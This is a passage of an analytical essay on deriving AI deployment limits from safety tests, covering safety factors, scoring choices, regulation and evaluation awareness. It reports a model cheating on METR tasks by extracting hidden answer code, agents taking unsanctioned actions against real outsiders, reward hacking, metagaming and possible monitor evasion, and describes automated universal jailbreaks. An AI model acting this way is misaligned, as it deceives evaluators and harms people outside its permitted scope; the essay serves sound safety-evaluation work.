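Running many tests creates a different problem, because the worst result partly reflects bad luck. Suppose a developer runs ten tests of 1,000 tasks each, and the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 in all of them. Each test will show one failure on average, but there is a 57% chance that at least one will show three or more. Three failures in 1,000 tasks give an upper bound of 1 in 129, almost eight times the true rate, and a limit of 26 tasks. Combining the tests would typically give ten failures in 10,000 tasks, an upper bound of 1 in 590 and a limit of 118 tasks.

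This error is at least on the safe side. The highest of the ten upper bounds can fall below the highest of the ten true rates only if the bound for the riskiest test is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. So the developer doesn't need a stricter confidence level as it adds tests. But the limit will be lower than necessary, and the gap grows with the number of tests.

The developer can check whether chance explains the differences between tests. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 everywhere, the chance that any of the ten tests would show eight or more failures would be about 1 in 10,000. If a test shows eight failures, the true rate for that test is therefore almost certainly higher, and the developer should use that result to set the limit. Three failures on a test are probably due to chance.

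### Harms that arise by separate routes

The lowest limit can also be too high. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI describes two ways a model with advanced hacking skills could cause severe harm. Malicious users could direct it to attack, or it could take unauthorised actions of its own. A test for one provides little evidence about the other, and the total harm is the sum of both.

Suppose the coding agent can delete files because it misreads an instruction or because a web page contains a hidden command, and a test of each route finds ten failures in 30,000 tasks. Assume c is 1 for both routes and every task in deployment is exposed to both. Either result alone gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,770 and a limit of about 350 tasks. But the two observed rates add up to 1 in 1,500, which is higher than that upper bound. Combining the 20 failures gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,030 and a limit of about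 205 tasks.

In general, the developer should replace c × p in the formula with the sum of c × p over all the routes. This makes the most difference when the routes are about equally risky. If one route has a rate of 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 10,000, the second adds only 10% to the sum. Summing separate upper bounds is slightly too cautious, because the rates are unlikely to be at their upper bounds together. In the example, it would give 177 tasks instead of 205.

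If neither test shows a failure, the most concerning result alone is enough to set the limit. With 30,000 tasks per route, a combined failure rate above 1 in 10,000 would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures in either test. The upper bound on the combined rate is therefore the same as the bound for one route.

Adding the rates assumes that one risk doesn't increase another, but OpenAI warned in its 2023 framework that its categories of risk were likely to interact. In an example from the 2025 framework, a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might get past OpenAI's monitoring, and the company could then lose its ability to track and limit all the other risks. The developer has to test abilities like these together.

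### Pooling, weighting and overall judgement

Pooling means adding up the failures and tasks from several tests and calculating one upper bound from the totals. It makes the best use of the data when the tests measure the same event under the same conditions and their results differ no more than chance would explain.

Pooling results from different kinds of tests can hide a danger. If an agent fails on none of 29,000 easy tasks and on 10 of 1,000 hard ones, the pooled failure rate is 1 in 3,000, but users who bring only hard tasks would face a rate of 1 in 100.

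A developer can also take a weighted average of the results. If the weights are shares of expected use, this is the reweighting already in the conversion factor, and it is better than taking the worst result because it estimates what users will experience. The method is much weaker if the weights reflect how relevant the developer considers each test. Suppose one converted result is 1 in 1,000 and another is 1 in 100,000, and the developer weights them 20% and 80%. The average is about 1 in 4,800, so the limit is almost five times as high as the worse result alone would allow. Nothing in the data supports the 80% weight, and a developer that sees the results first can choose weights that produce the limit it wants.

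Some evidence doesn't come as rates. A developer may have an exam score, a report from biologists who spent a day with the model and a failure rate for its safeguards. It can combine these in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide such a case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. They point out that when AI developers rely on proxy measures or comparisons with existing systems, the argument has to rest on induction and statistics rather than strict deduction.

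A safety case is preferable when the results are too different to put on a common scale, or when the developer understands why the results disagree. It also gives reviewers something specific to challenge. But a developer that wants to release its model can nearly always find an argument that the reassuring evidence matters more. This is another reason to treat the calculated limit as a maximum that other evidence can only lower.

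### When to discard an alarming result

An alarming result can be wrong, and a developer shouldn't have to keep a limit that comes from a broken test. Good reasons to discard a result include a grading error, a fault in the test software, or a failure that requires a permission users won't have. Contamination is another, because a model that has seen the answers, or can look them up, gets a high score without having the ability the test should measure. In the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI reports a lower score for its earlier model o3 on a test of laboratory protocols than the 43% it first published, because it had since removed more contamination.

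A suspected fault in a test is a reason to fix the test and run it again. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra again did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and even found and used two previously unknown flaws. Dismissing the perfect score would therefore have meant ignoring a correct warning.

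A developer shouldn't set aside a concerning result just because other tests went well or the result was surprising. If no fault has been found in the test, a clean rerun isn't sufficient reason either, because the developer should count both runs. If the replay with one failure in 6,000 tasks is followed by 6,000 clean ones, the two runs together support a limit of about 510 tasks. Leaving out the first run would lower the supported limit to 400.

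Developers should write down the acceptable reasons for discarding a result before they see any results. Almost every test has some flaw, and people look harder for flaws in results they dislike. Suppose a developer inspects only the alarming results and finds a plausible fault in half of them, regardless of whether those results are correct. It will discard half of its true warnings and miss similar faults in the reassuring results. Written reasons also let an outside reviewer check that the developer inspected both kinds of result in the same way.

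### How scoring can change which result is worst

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had to decide what to do with runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these runs:

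| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none published |

Suppose a developer requires a tighter limit for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about one working week. METR's standard method puts Sol well below that, so another test would set the limit. Under either of the other scoring methods, the time horizon might set it. The scoring method also determines whether Sol ranks below or far above Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had reached at least 16 hours according to The Decoder.

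A lack of data can produce the most alarming bound, as happened when METR discarded the cheating runs. That left it with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative at this level, and the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Long tasks were already scarce, with only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite taking 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

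Counting cheating as success overstates a model's software skill, because copying a hidden answer doesn't show that the model could have done the work. Counting it as failure makes a model look less capable, and therefore less concerning, the more it breaks the rules. A developer can avoid both errors by scoring the same runs twice, once for legitimate success and once for rule-breaking, and letting either score restrict the release.

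METR considered none of its three estimates robust. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to make an overall judgement that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

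### Precautionary classifications in practice

AI companies apply a related principle when they classify models by capability. If a company can't show that a model is below a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires stronger safeguards both for models that reach a threshold and for models that the company has not yet found to be sufficiently far below one.

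In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this. But the model was clearly better than its predecessor on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. This is close to letting the most concerning results set the limit, although Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if further tests were reassuring.

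In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its system card reports mixed results. The agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. It scored highest of the models tested on laboratory protocols, but below the median expert's 42%. In a test by the biosecurity group SecureBio, it answered four of ten very hard biology questions, while o3 averaged 1.5. That result looks the most alarming, but the test was small, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any other model in the comparison.

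OpenAI based its decision on more than one test, arguing that a series of small improvements, each minor by itself, could together carry a model over the threshold. A developer that considers only the worst result could miss this gradual change if no single result stood out. OpenAI made the same precautionary classification for gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached "Critical", the company's highest level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI based this early judgement on preliminary tests and expert assessments. By 1 September it had more evidence and concluded that Astra met the threshold,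 and it restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber capabilities.

Anthropic took the opposite approach with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when it had to decide whether the model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the tests designed to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and concluded that the model was below the threshold. It admitted, when it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage, that such a judgement required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

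METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the survey. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was a probability below 50% that the model would meet the threshold within three months, which could mean 1% or 49%. Five of the 16 chose a more alarming answer. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. According to METR, one of the five never directly said so. Anthropic did not follow up with the other eleven, so it would not have learned if any of them had chosen the reassuring answer because they misread the question.

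METR found the evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. A developer that set its limit by the five alarming answers would therefore probably have been too cautious. But METR reached its view partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. No developer has that evidence when it sets an initial limit.

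## Choosing the safety factor

The safety factor F = 5 used so far for the coding agent is a placeholder. To justify a value for F, the developer has to work out which errors the upper bound p and the conversion factor c leave out, and how large those errors could be.

### What the factor has to cover

Conversion error is the uncertainty around c. OpenAI's replays of real conversations usually predicted misbehaviour rates to within a factor of 2 to 5, but one rate turned out to be 21 times as high as forecast. A developer that uses its best estimate of c needs a safety factor that allows for errors like this.

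Incomplete elicitation means that users get more out of a model than the testers did. Angell and colleagues found that simple repetition made a large difference for one small model, but that gain can't serve as a factor for every system, so the developer has to estimate how hard its own users will try to elicit more from the model. The factor for accidental deletions by the coding agent needs little allowance for elicitation, because nobody is trying to cause them.

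For a capability test, the margin has to be in the test's own units, because dividing a number of tasks by F can't correct a measured level of difficulty. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for AI companies, sets extra protections for a model that has a 50% chance of solving hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. A developer that thinks better elicitation could double the length of the challenges its model can solve would apply the protections once the model tests at four hours.

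A system can also become more capable after testing, even if the developer doesn't retrain it, when users share better prompts or connect it to other software.

Safeguards can also weaken. Clymer and colleagues note that their effectiveness can change after release as the pool of attackers grows. Longer stages need a larger allowance for this. If the share of harmful requests that get through doubles every month, the average is about 1.4 times the starting rate over a one-month stage and about 3.4 times over a three-month stage.

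Finally, a small release may by chance include unusually exposed users. Suppose 1 user in 20 works in a way that makes deletions 20 times as likely. The developer would expect one such person among 20 users, but there is about a 7.5% chance of three or more. Three would make the overall failure rate twice what the developer expected. A factor of 2 would cover that case, but a cap on tasks per user would protect the exposed users more directly.

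### Counting each error once

F should cover only the errors that p and c don't already allow for. An error belongs in p if more test tasks of the same kind would reduce it. If the developer knows how the test differs from deployment and roughly how much that matters, the correction belongs in c.

| Source of error | Where to count it |
|---|---|
| Too few test tasks | p |
| Many tasks from the same template | p, through a smaller effective number of tasks |
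| Failures that the grader misses | p, divided by the grader's sensitivity |
| A known difference in the mix of tasks | c |
| Uncertainty about how well c fits | F |
| Changes in users, tools or safeguards after the test | F |

A developer can easily count conversion error twice. When the coding agent's developer reweighted its test for the higher share of clean-up tasks, the best estimate of c was 2.9 and the highest possible value was 4. A developer that uses 4 in the formula has already allowed for the worst mix of failures and shouldn't raise F for the same reason. It still needs some allowance in F for clean-up tasks that are harder in deployment than in the test.

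Choosing a safety factor also takes care when the test is deliberately harsh, because the test already includes some margin. Clymer and colleagues assume that a developer hires testers who are more competent, on average, than the novices it is worried about. An extra allowance for somewhat more skilled novices would then partly count that difference in skill twice.

Past forecast errors can also include sampling error that p already covers. Suppose an earlier test found 2 failures in 100,000 responses, and the rate after release was 35 in 100,000. The real rate was 17.5 times the observed rate, but only 5.6 times the test's upper bound of 6.3 in 100,000. Since the formula uses the upper bound, F would have had to cover only the factor of 5.6.

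### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

European rules require a safety margin but leave its size open. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would concern only about 5 to 15 companies.

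Measure 4.1 of the chapter asks a company to define measurable risk tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company then uses these tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. In doing so it must include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" and takes into account limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

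| Area | Examples in the Code | Matching part of F |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of risk | Capabilities that improve after the assessment | Improvement after testing |
| Risk assessments | Too little elicitation; how accurate similar assessments were | Incomplete elicitation and conversion error |
| Safety and security measures | Measures that someone gets around, switches off or subverts | Weakening safeguards |

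This list doesn't include unusually exposed users, although a company could treat them as a source of risk. The Code also doesn't require the margin to be a number. It accepts estimates such as "moderate" or "critical". A company that uses these can't divide by F, but it could act as though the risk were one grade higher.

A company that finds a risk unacceptable must take measures before it proceeds, such as restricting or withholding the model, adding protections and repeating the assessment. The Code's examples of protections include giving access to vetted users first and expanding it gradually as the company monitors what happens, which is close to an initial deployment limit. The company must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision, details the margin and describes foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

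The AI Office, which enforces these rules, has since focused its guidance on other parts of the Code. At a meeting on 17 July 2026, it explained to companies that have signed the Code how data on real use can supplement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk. The AI Office does not appear to have set a numerical value for the margin in any of its guidance.

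A developer may have to defend the safety factor it picks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, and in late August the AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information. Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The answers will be hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risk, and that their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

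### Buffers in developers' frameworks

AI companies have used buffers in their safety policies, though mostly to decide when to retest a model. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic measured the buffer in effective compute, which includes improvements in algorithms as well as the computing power used in training. It planned to test its models after every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold buffer between its warning threshold and the level it was worried about. Because the buffer was larger than the interval between tests, training could continue during testing.

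METR's template suggests lighter tests at every doubling of effective compute, after each phase of further training, and before new teams get access or the model receives new tools. A company that tests more often can use a smaller buffer, because less can change between tests. Similarly, F can be smaller if the developer plans to review the limit after two weeks rather than six months, because safeguards have less time to weaken.

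But a buffer in effective compute can't be used as F, because nobody knows how many more files an agent would delete, or how much more harm a criminal could do, after a sixfold increase in effective compute. The relationship could differ for every kind of harm, and more compute might well reduce the rate of accidental deletions.

Precautionary classifications, such as those of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, are another way to build in caution. METR's template makes this a general rule by presuming that any model with similar scores on the biological proxy tests has reached the dangerous tier, unless stronger evidence, such as a laboratory study with novices, indicates otherwise. This rule and OpenAI's conservative upper bound for models that may be sandbagging help a company decide which protections a model needs, but neither gives it a number to divide by. The template's guidance on the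 size of the margin repeats the three areas in the Code and suggests that a company might base its allowance for poor elicitation on historical precedent.

### Three ways to set the number

The simplest way to choose F is to adopt a convention, such as the factor of 10 for first doses of drugs. This is quick, and a developer that fixes the factor in advance can't adjust it later to get the limit it wants. But a convention applies the same factor to a well-studied chatbot and an entirely new kind of agent. A factor of 10 would have covered the typical errors in OpenAI's forecasts but not the largest.

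A developer with a record of earlier releases can use its past forecast errors instead. It divides each real rate by the forecast, corrects for anything already in p or c, and picks a factor that would have covered nearly all the results. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI had 20 forecasts. The largest ratio was 21, and the median, which would be the next model's c, was about 1.2. Dividing 21 by 1.2 gives an F of about 17. If the next forecast error is a random draw from the same distribution as the previous 20, it has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding them all, so this factor would be enough about 95% of the time.

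That calculation treats the 20 errors as independent, but they came from one release and one test environment, where a single fault can spoil several forecasts. OpenAI has also since corrected a suspected fault, so the largest error may not recur. Even if the errors are independent, 20 give little information about the tail of the distribution. A developer needs 59 independent errors to be 95% confident that the largest is at least as large as the true 95th percentile. With 20, the confidence is only 64%.

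The most detailed way to choose the factor is to build a probability model. The developer describes each remaining error by a distribution, combines the distributions and picks a percentile of the result. Suppose there are three independent errors, for conversion, later improvement and weakening safeguards. Each is the ratio of the true value to the estimate and has a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve), with a median of 1 and a 5% chance of exceeding 10.

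A cautious developer might take the 95th percentile of each error and multiply them, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. But it would be very unlucky for all three errors to be that large at once. The errors multiply, so their logarithms add, and for independent errors the variances of the logarithms add as well. On a base-10 scale, each logarithm has its 95th percentile at 1. The 95th percentile of the sum is therefore √3, or about 1.73, instead of 3:

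F = 10^√3 ≈ 54

A factor of 1,000 would be too small only about once in 460 cases. A single factor of 10 for all three errors would be too small in 17% of cases, and the placeholder of 5 in about 25%. With a harm budget of 1, a c of 1 and an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, the methods give the coding agent very different limits:

| Method | Safety factor F | Limit in tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | 10 | 1,000 |
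| Largest of 20 past errors | 17 | about 590 |
| 95th percentile of the combined error | 54 | about 185 |
| Three 95th percentiles multiplied | 1,000 | 10 |

The second row applies chatbot errors to a coding agent, and the last two rows use invented distributions. The table therefore shows how much the limit depends on the method, but it doesn't show which limit is right.

The value of 54 depends on the errors being independent, and they may not be. Skilled attackers, for instance, can get more out of a model and get past its safeguards more often, so a release that attracts them will have both errors at once. If the logarithms of the three errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the 95th percentile rises to about 155. If the errors always rise and fall together, it reaches 1,000, and multiplying the separate factors is then correct.

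The developer also has to decide whether F should keep the expected harm within the budget on average or in nearly every case. In the model with three errors, the median error is 1, but rare, very large underestimates raise the average to about 19. A factor of 19 would keep the expected harm within the budget on average over the possible errors, while a stricter factor of 54 would keep it within the budget in 95% of cases. When the uncertainty is very wide, the 95th percentile becomes the less strict choice. With six such errors, the average is about 360 and the 95th percentile only about 280, so a developer that used the percentile would exceed its budget on average.

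A full model makes all these assumptions visible, but someone still has to supply the distributions, and for a new kind of system they will largely be guesses. A developer can instead make each part of the estimate cautious separately, as Clymer and colleagues do. A reviewer can then check the parts one at a time without agreeing on any distribution. As with multiplied factors, however, several cautious steps can make the overall estimate far more cautious than anyone intended, and nobody can tell by how much.

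For harms that a developer can count, a reasonable compromise is to use the higher of the simple probability model's result and the largest past error. As the record of releases grows, the developer can rely more on past errors. This approach fits the Code's reference to the accuracy of similar past assessments, although the Code doesn't prescribe it.

### What excess caution costs

A factor that is too large delays both useful work and the evidence that could justify a higher limit. If the coding agent completes 185 tasks without a failure, its developer can put an upper bound of about 1.6% on the failure rate in real use. After 10 tasks without a failure, the bound is still 26%, so a developer that multiplied its factors would learn very little from the first stage.

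Very large safety factors can also make people stop taking the calculation seriously. In an invented example, 5 of 100 planned releases are dangerous. A very large factor blocks all 5 but also 57 safe releases, so only about 1 alarm in 12 is real. A moderate factor blocks 4 dangerous releases and 10 safe ones, so 2 alarms in 7 are real. If managers get used to false alarms under the very large factor and override half of all alarms at random, it will stop only 2.5 dangerous releases on average, compared with 4 under the moderate factor if managers follow its alarms. The stricter method can therefore be less safe once people react to it.

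Companies have a motive to override an alarm when a competitor is ahead. Some safety policies contain "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company may consider going further than it otherwise would because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. CADE reports that at the July 2026 meeting, the AI Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A developer whose limits are plainly too strict will find it easier to argue that its circumstances are exceptional.

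None of this justifies a small factor when the developer has little evidence. Three past releases with small errors are weak evidence that a factor of 2 is enough, because a developer whose errors are large in one release out of ten could easily see three small ones in a row. A developer with so short a record can defend a moderate factor only if the harm is reversible and they will notice it quickly.

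### Keeping the estimate apart from the decision

A safety factor mixes two questions. How wrong the estimate could be is a question for evidence, but how much of that possible error to guard against is a decision about what risk to accept. In the model with three errors, the evidence stays the same in every row of this table:

| Share of cases in which F is large enough | Safety factor F | Limit in tasks |
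|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | about 450 |
| 95% | 54 | about 185 |
| 99% | 280 | about 36 |

American regulators faced this problem with chemicals. By the early 1980s, different agencies were deriving very different risk estimates from the same studies because they used different statistical assumptions. In 1983 the National Research Council responded with a report known as the Red Book, which distinguished risk assessment (how large the harm is and how sure anyone can be) from risk management (what to do about it). *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay that applies this history to AI, explains why the committee separated the two. When one process settles both questions, people tailor the assessment to the policy they want, and the policy then looks as though it followed from the science alone.

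The essay also shows why the separation is hard to maintain. Regulators have to extrapolate from high doses to low ones, and their choice of curve includes a judgment about how much caution is right. Radiation regulators have long assumed that even the smallest dose carries a proportional risk of cancer. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to reconsider that assumption and adopt limits based on a threshold. According to the essay, the order cited no supporting evidence and served the aim of expanding nuclear power. An AI company could similarly raise a deployment limit by changing a default correlation or percentile, without saying that it had decided to accept more risk.

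Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that AI companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without prescribing how companies make them.

One team could estimate p, c and the distribution of the remaining errors, then report the resulting deployment limit at several percentiles. The people accountable for the consequences would then choose the percentile and the harm budget, and record their reasons. The EU Code already calls for companies to assign separate responsibilities for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risk. A company could use these roles to separate the estimate from the decision, though the Code's division of responsibilities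 doesn't by itself do so.

A serious objection to relying on such a procedure comes from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whom the essay cites. He thought that risk assessment was an attempt to make precise something that can't be, and that ever finer calculations could become a permanent reason to delay action on harms people were already experiencing. A developer can partly answer this by setting a deadline for the estimate and a low default limit that applies until someone has justified a higher one. The default limit then provides protection from the start, and further analysis delays only the expansion.

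## When a test does not stand for the deployment

A safety factor can correct a test result that is wrong by some ratio, but not the result of a test that measures something other than the harm, because that result may stay the same however often the harm occurs in deployment.

Suppose a developer ran two tests on three earlier coding agents and later learned how often each agent deleted files without permission in real use. All the rates in this invented example are per 100,000 tasks:

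| Agent | Rate in use | Rate in test A | Use divided by A | Rate in test B | Use divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Second | 12 | 5 | 2.4 | 60 | 0.2 |
| Third | 70 | 20 | 3.5 | 2 | 35 |

Test A understates the real rate by a fairly stable ratio, so the developer can set the conversion factor c to about 3 and let the safety factor F cover the variation. Test B has no stable ratio to the real rate, and the agent that looked safest in it was the most dangerous in use. A factor of 35 would have covered all three agents, but the developer has no reason to think it would cover a fourth.

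Most developers don't have such a record, especially for a new kind of system. They need some other reason to believe that the test result and the harm will rise and fall together.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that medical researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, usually because it is quicker to observe. A trial can show within weeks whether a new drug lowers blood pressure, but it may need thousands of patients and several years to show whether the drug prevents strokes.

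A surrogate can be strongly correlated with the outcome and still mislead. Stained fingers are common among people who later develop lung cancer, because smoking causes both, but cleaning the fingers doesn't prevent cancer. Even if the surrogate contributes to the outcome, a treatment may also affect the outcome in some other way. Under a strict condition that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, a valid surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. If a doctor knows a patient's surrogate measurement, learning which treatment the patient received should then not help predict the outcome.

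The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the best-known example of a surrogate that failed. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress these beats because they expected this to save lives. The trial tested whether encainide, flecainide and moricizine prevented deaths.

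The investigators first gave each patient the drugs. Those whose extra beats fell were then randomly assigned to either a drug that had suppressed them or a placebo, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone who entered the main comparison. In 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. Echt, Liebson and colleagues reported in 1991 that after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The trial continued with moricizine, but the investigators stopped that part too in 1991, after an excess of deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

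The drugs suppress extra beats by slowing the heart's electrical signals, but slower signals can also trigger a fatal rhythm, particularly where the heart muscle is short of blood. A cautious doctor who divided the expected benefit by ten before the trial would still have expected a benefit, because dividing an estimated effect makes it smaller but can't turn a benefit into a harm.

Some surrogates do work. Several types of drug that lower blood pressure also prevent strokes, which researchers know from trials that measured both. Kaur concludes that in AI, too, a proxy supports claims about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned.

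In AI, the treatment is whatever the developer changes about the model. Suppose that among a company's earlier models, those that refused more of the harmful requests in a test also caused less harm in use. The company then trains its next model on requests like those in the test. The model's score improves, but it may comply as often as before when users phrase harmful requests differently. The correlation found among the earlier models may not hold for a model trained to do well on the test.

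Kaur sets three conditions for generalising from a test to deployment. The test must be large enough, its inputs must represent those in deployment, and the system must pass because it has a real safety property rather than because it has practised passing. Running more test tasks helps only with the first condition. For example, TeGenero tested its drug TGN1412 on monkeys, and using more monkeys would not have made the test more relevant to people.

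### Sources of mismatch

The most familiar mismatch is that the test and the deployment have different users and tasks. Reweighting the test results can correct for a different mix of tasks, but not for anything the test never included. For example, engineers testing a coding agent might ask it to remove the temporary files in a named folder, while customers ask it to "free up some space". If the agent deletes the wrong files mainly when a request is vague, a test with only precise requests doesn't measure how often it will do so in deployment.

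If an agent fails at a constant rate per hour, evaluators can adjust the results of a short test for longer runs by scaling them by running time. This does not work if long runs cause new kinds of failure, for example because the agent loses track of an instruction it received hours earlier.

A short test can also understate what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. AISI later tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra broke in on every completed run but took a median of 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If AISI had stopped each run after 40 hours, it would have recorded at least half of these successes as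 failures.

An AI system with real tools and permissions can cause harms that it could not cause in the test. In one exercise, AISI compared two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. It gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Some agents then took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, whose model GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, the instructions listed the networks that the agents were allowed to attack but did not explicitly say how they could use the open internet. A closed simulation would have produced no harm to outsiders in any number of runs. Applying the rule of three to those runs would have given a low upper bound on the rate of such harm, but the bound would not have applied to agents with internet access.

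Adaptive attackers raise the failure rate after the test. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. These are prompts that get a wide range of forbidden requests past a model's safeguards. A safeguard that stops 999 of 1,000 ordinary attempts might stop almost none once such a prompt is public. The ratio between the two failure rates would then be close to 1,000. The developer can't tell from the test when this will happen, and so can't estimate a fixed c.

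Copies of a system can also affect one another. Suppose 20 copies of the coding agent share a file of working notes. If one copy finds a shortcut that deletes users' files and records it in the notes, and the other 19 follow it, one discovery causes 20 deletions. In that case c is 20, and with 200 copies it would be 200. Testing one copy at a time would not reveal this. OpenAI has said that more than 1,000 agents were involved in an incident targeting Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. A developer that has tested only single agents should cap the number of copies that can communicate, as well as the number of tasks.

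### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. To measure it in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues collected records of the model's work from real ChatGPT conversations, replayed conversations and six groups of traditional tests. They then had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify each record as coming from a test or from ordinary use. They also used other models to search GPT-5.2's private reasoning for "metagaming" (reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee its work) and for statements that it was being tested for alignment.

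| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The copy that classified the records relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

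These results show that GPT-5.2 can tell traditional tests from real use almost perfectly when asked, but not that it did so while taking the tests. The copy had the complete record and a direct question, whereas the model taking the test had neither. In the tests for scheming, in which a model might secretly work against its instructions, the copy classified 99.99% of the records as tests, but the model's own reasoning mentioned being tested in only 26.8% of them. The model may have noticed more often without writing it down.

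The evidence that awareness changed the model's behaviour is weaker still. Williams and colleagues had a monitoring model rate how much metagaming influenced GPT-5.2's decisions, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 72.7 in tests of reward hacking, where a model seeks a high score without doing the task properly. In real conversations it was 0.08. The difference suggests an effect, but the ratings are one model's interpretation of another's reasoning. To measure the change in behaviour, researchers would have to give the model the same tasks with and without signs of a test, then compare how often it misbehaves.

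Such a comparison could show a difference in either direction. A model that expects someone to check its honesty may behave better than usual, while one thinking about how to satisfy a grader may cheat more than it would for a user. Low awareness doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. The replayed conversations looked almost exactly as realistic as real ones by these measures, but the forecast of calculator hacking was still too low by a factor of 21.

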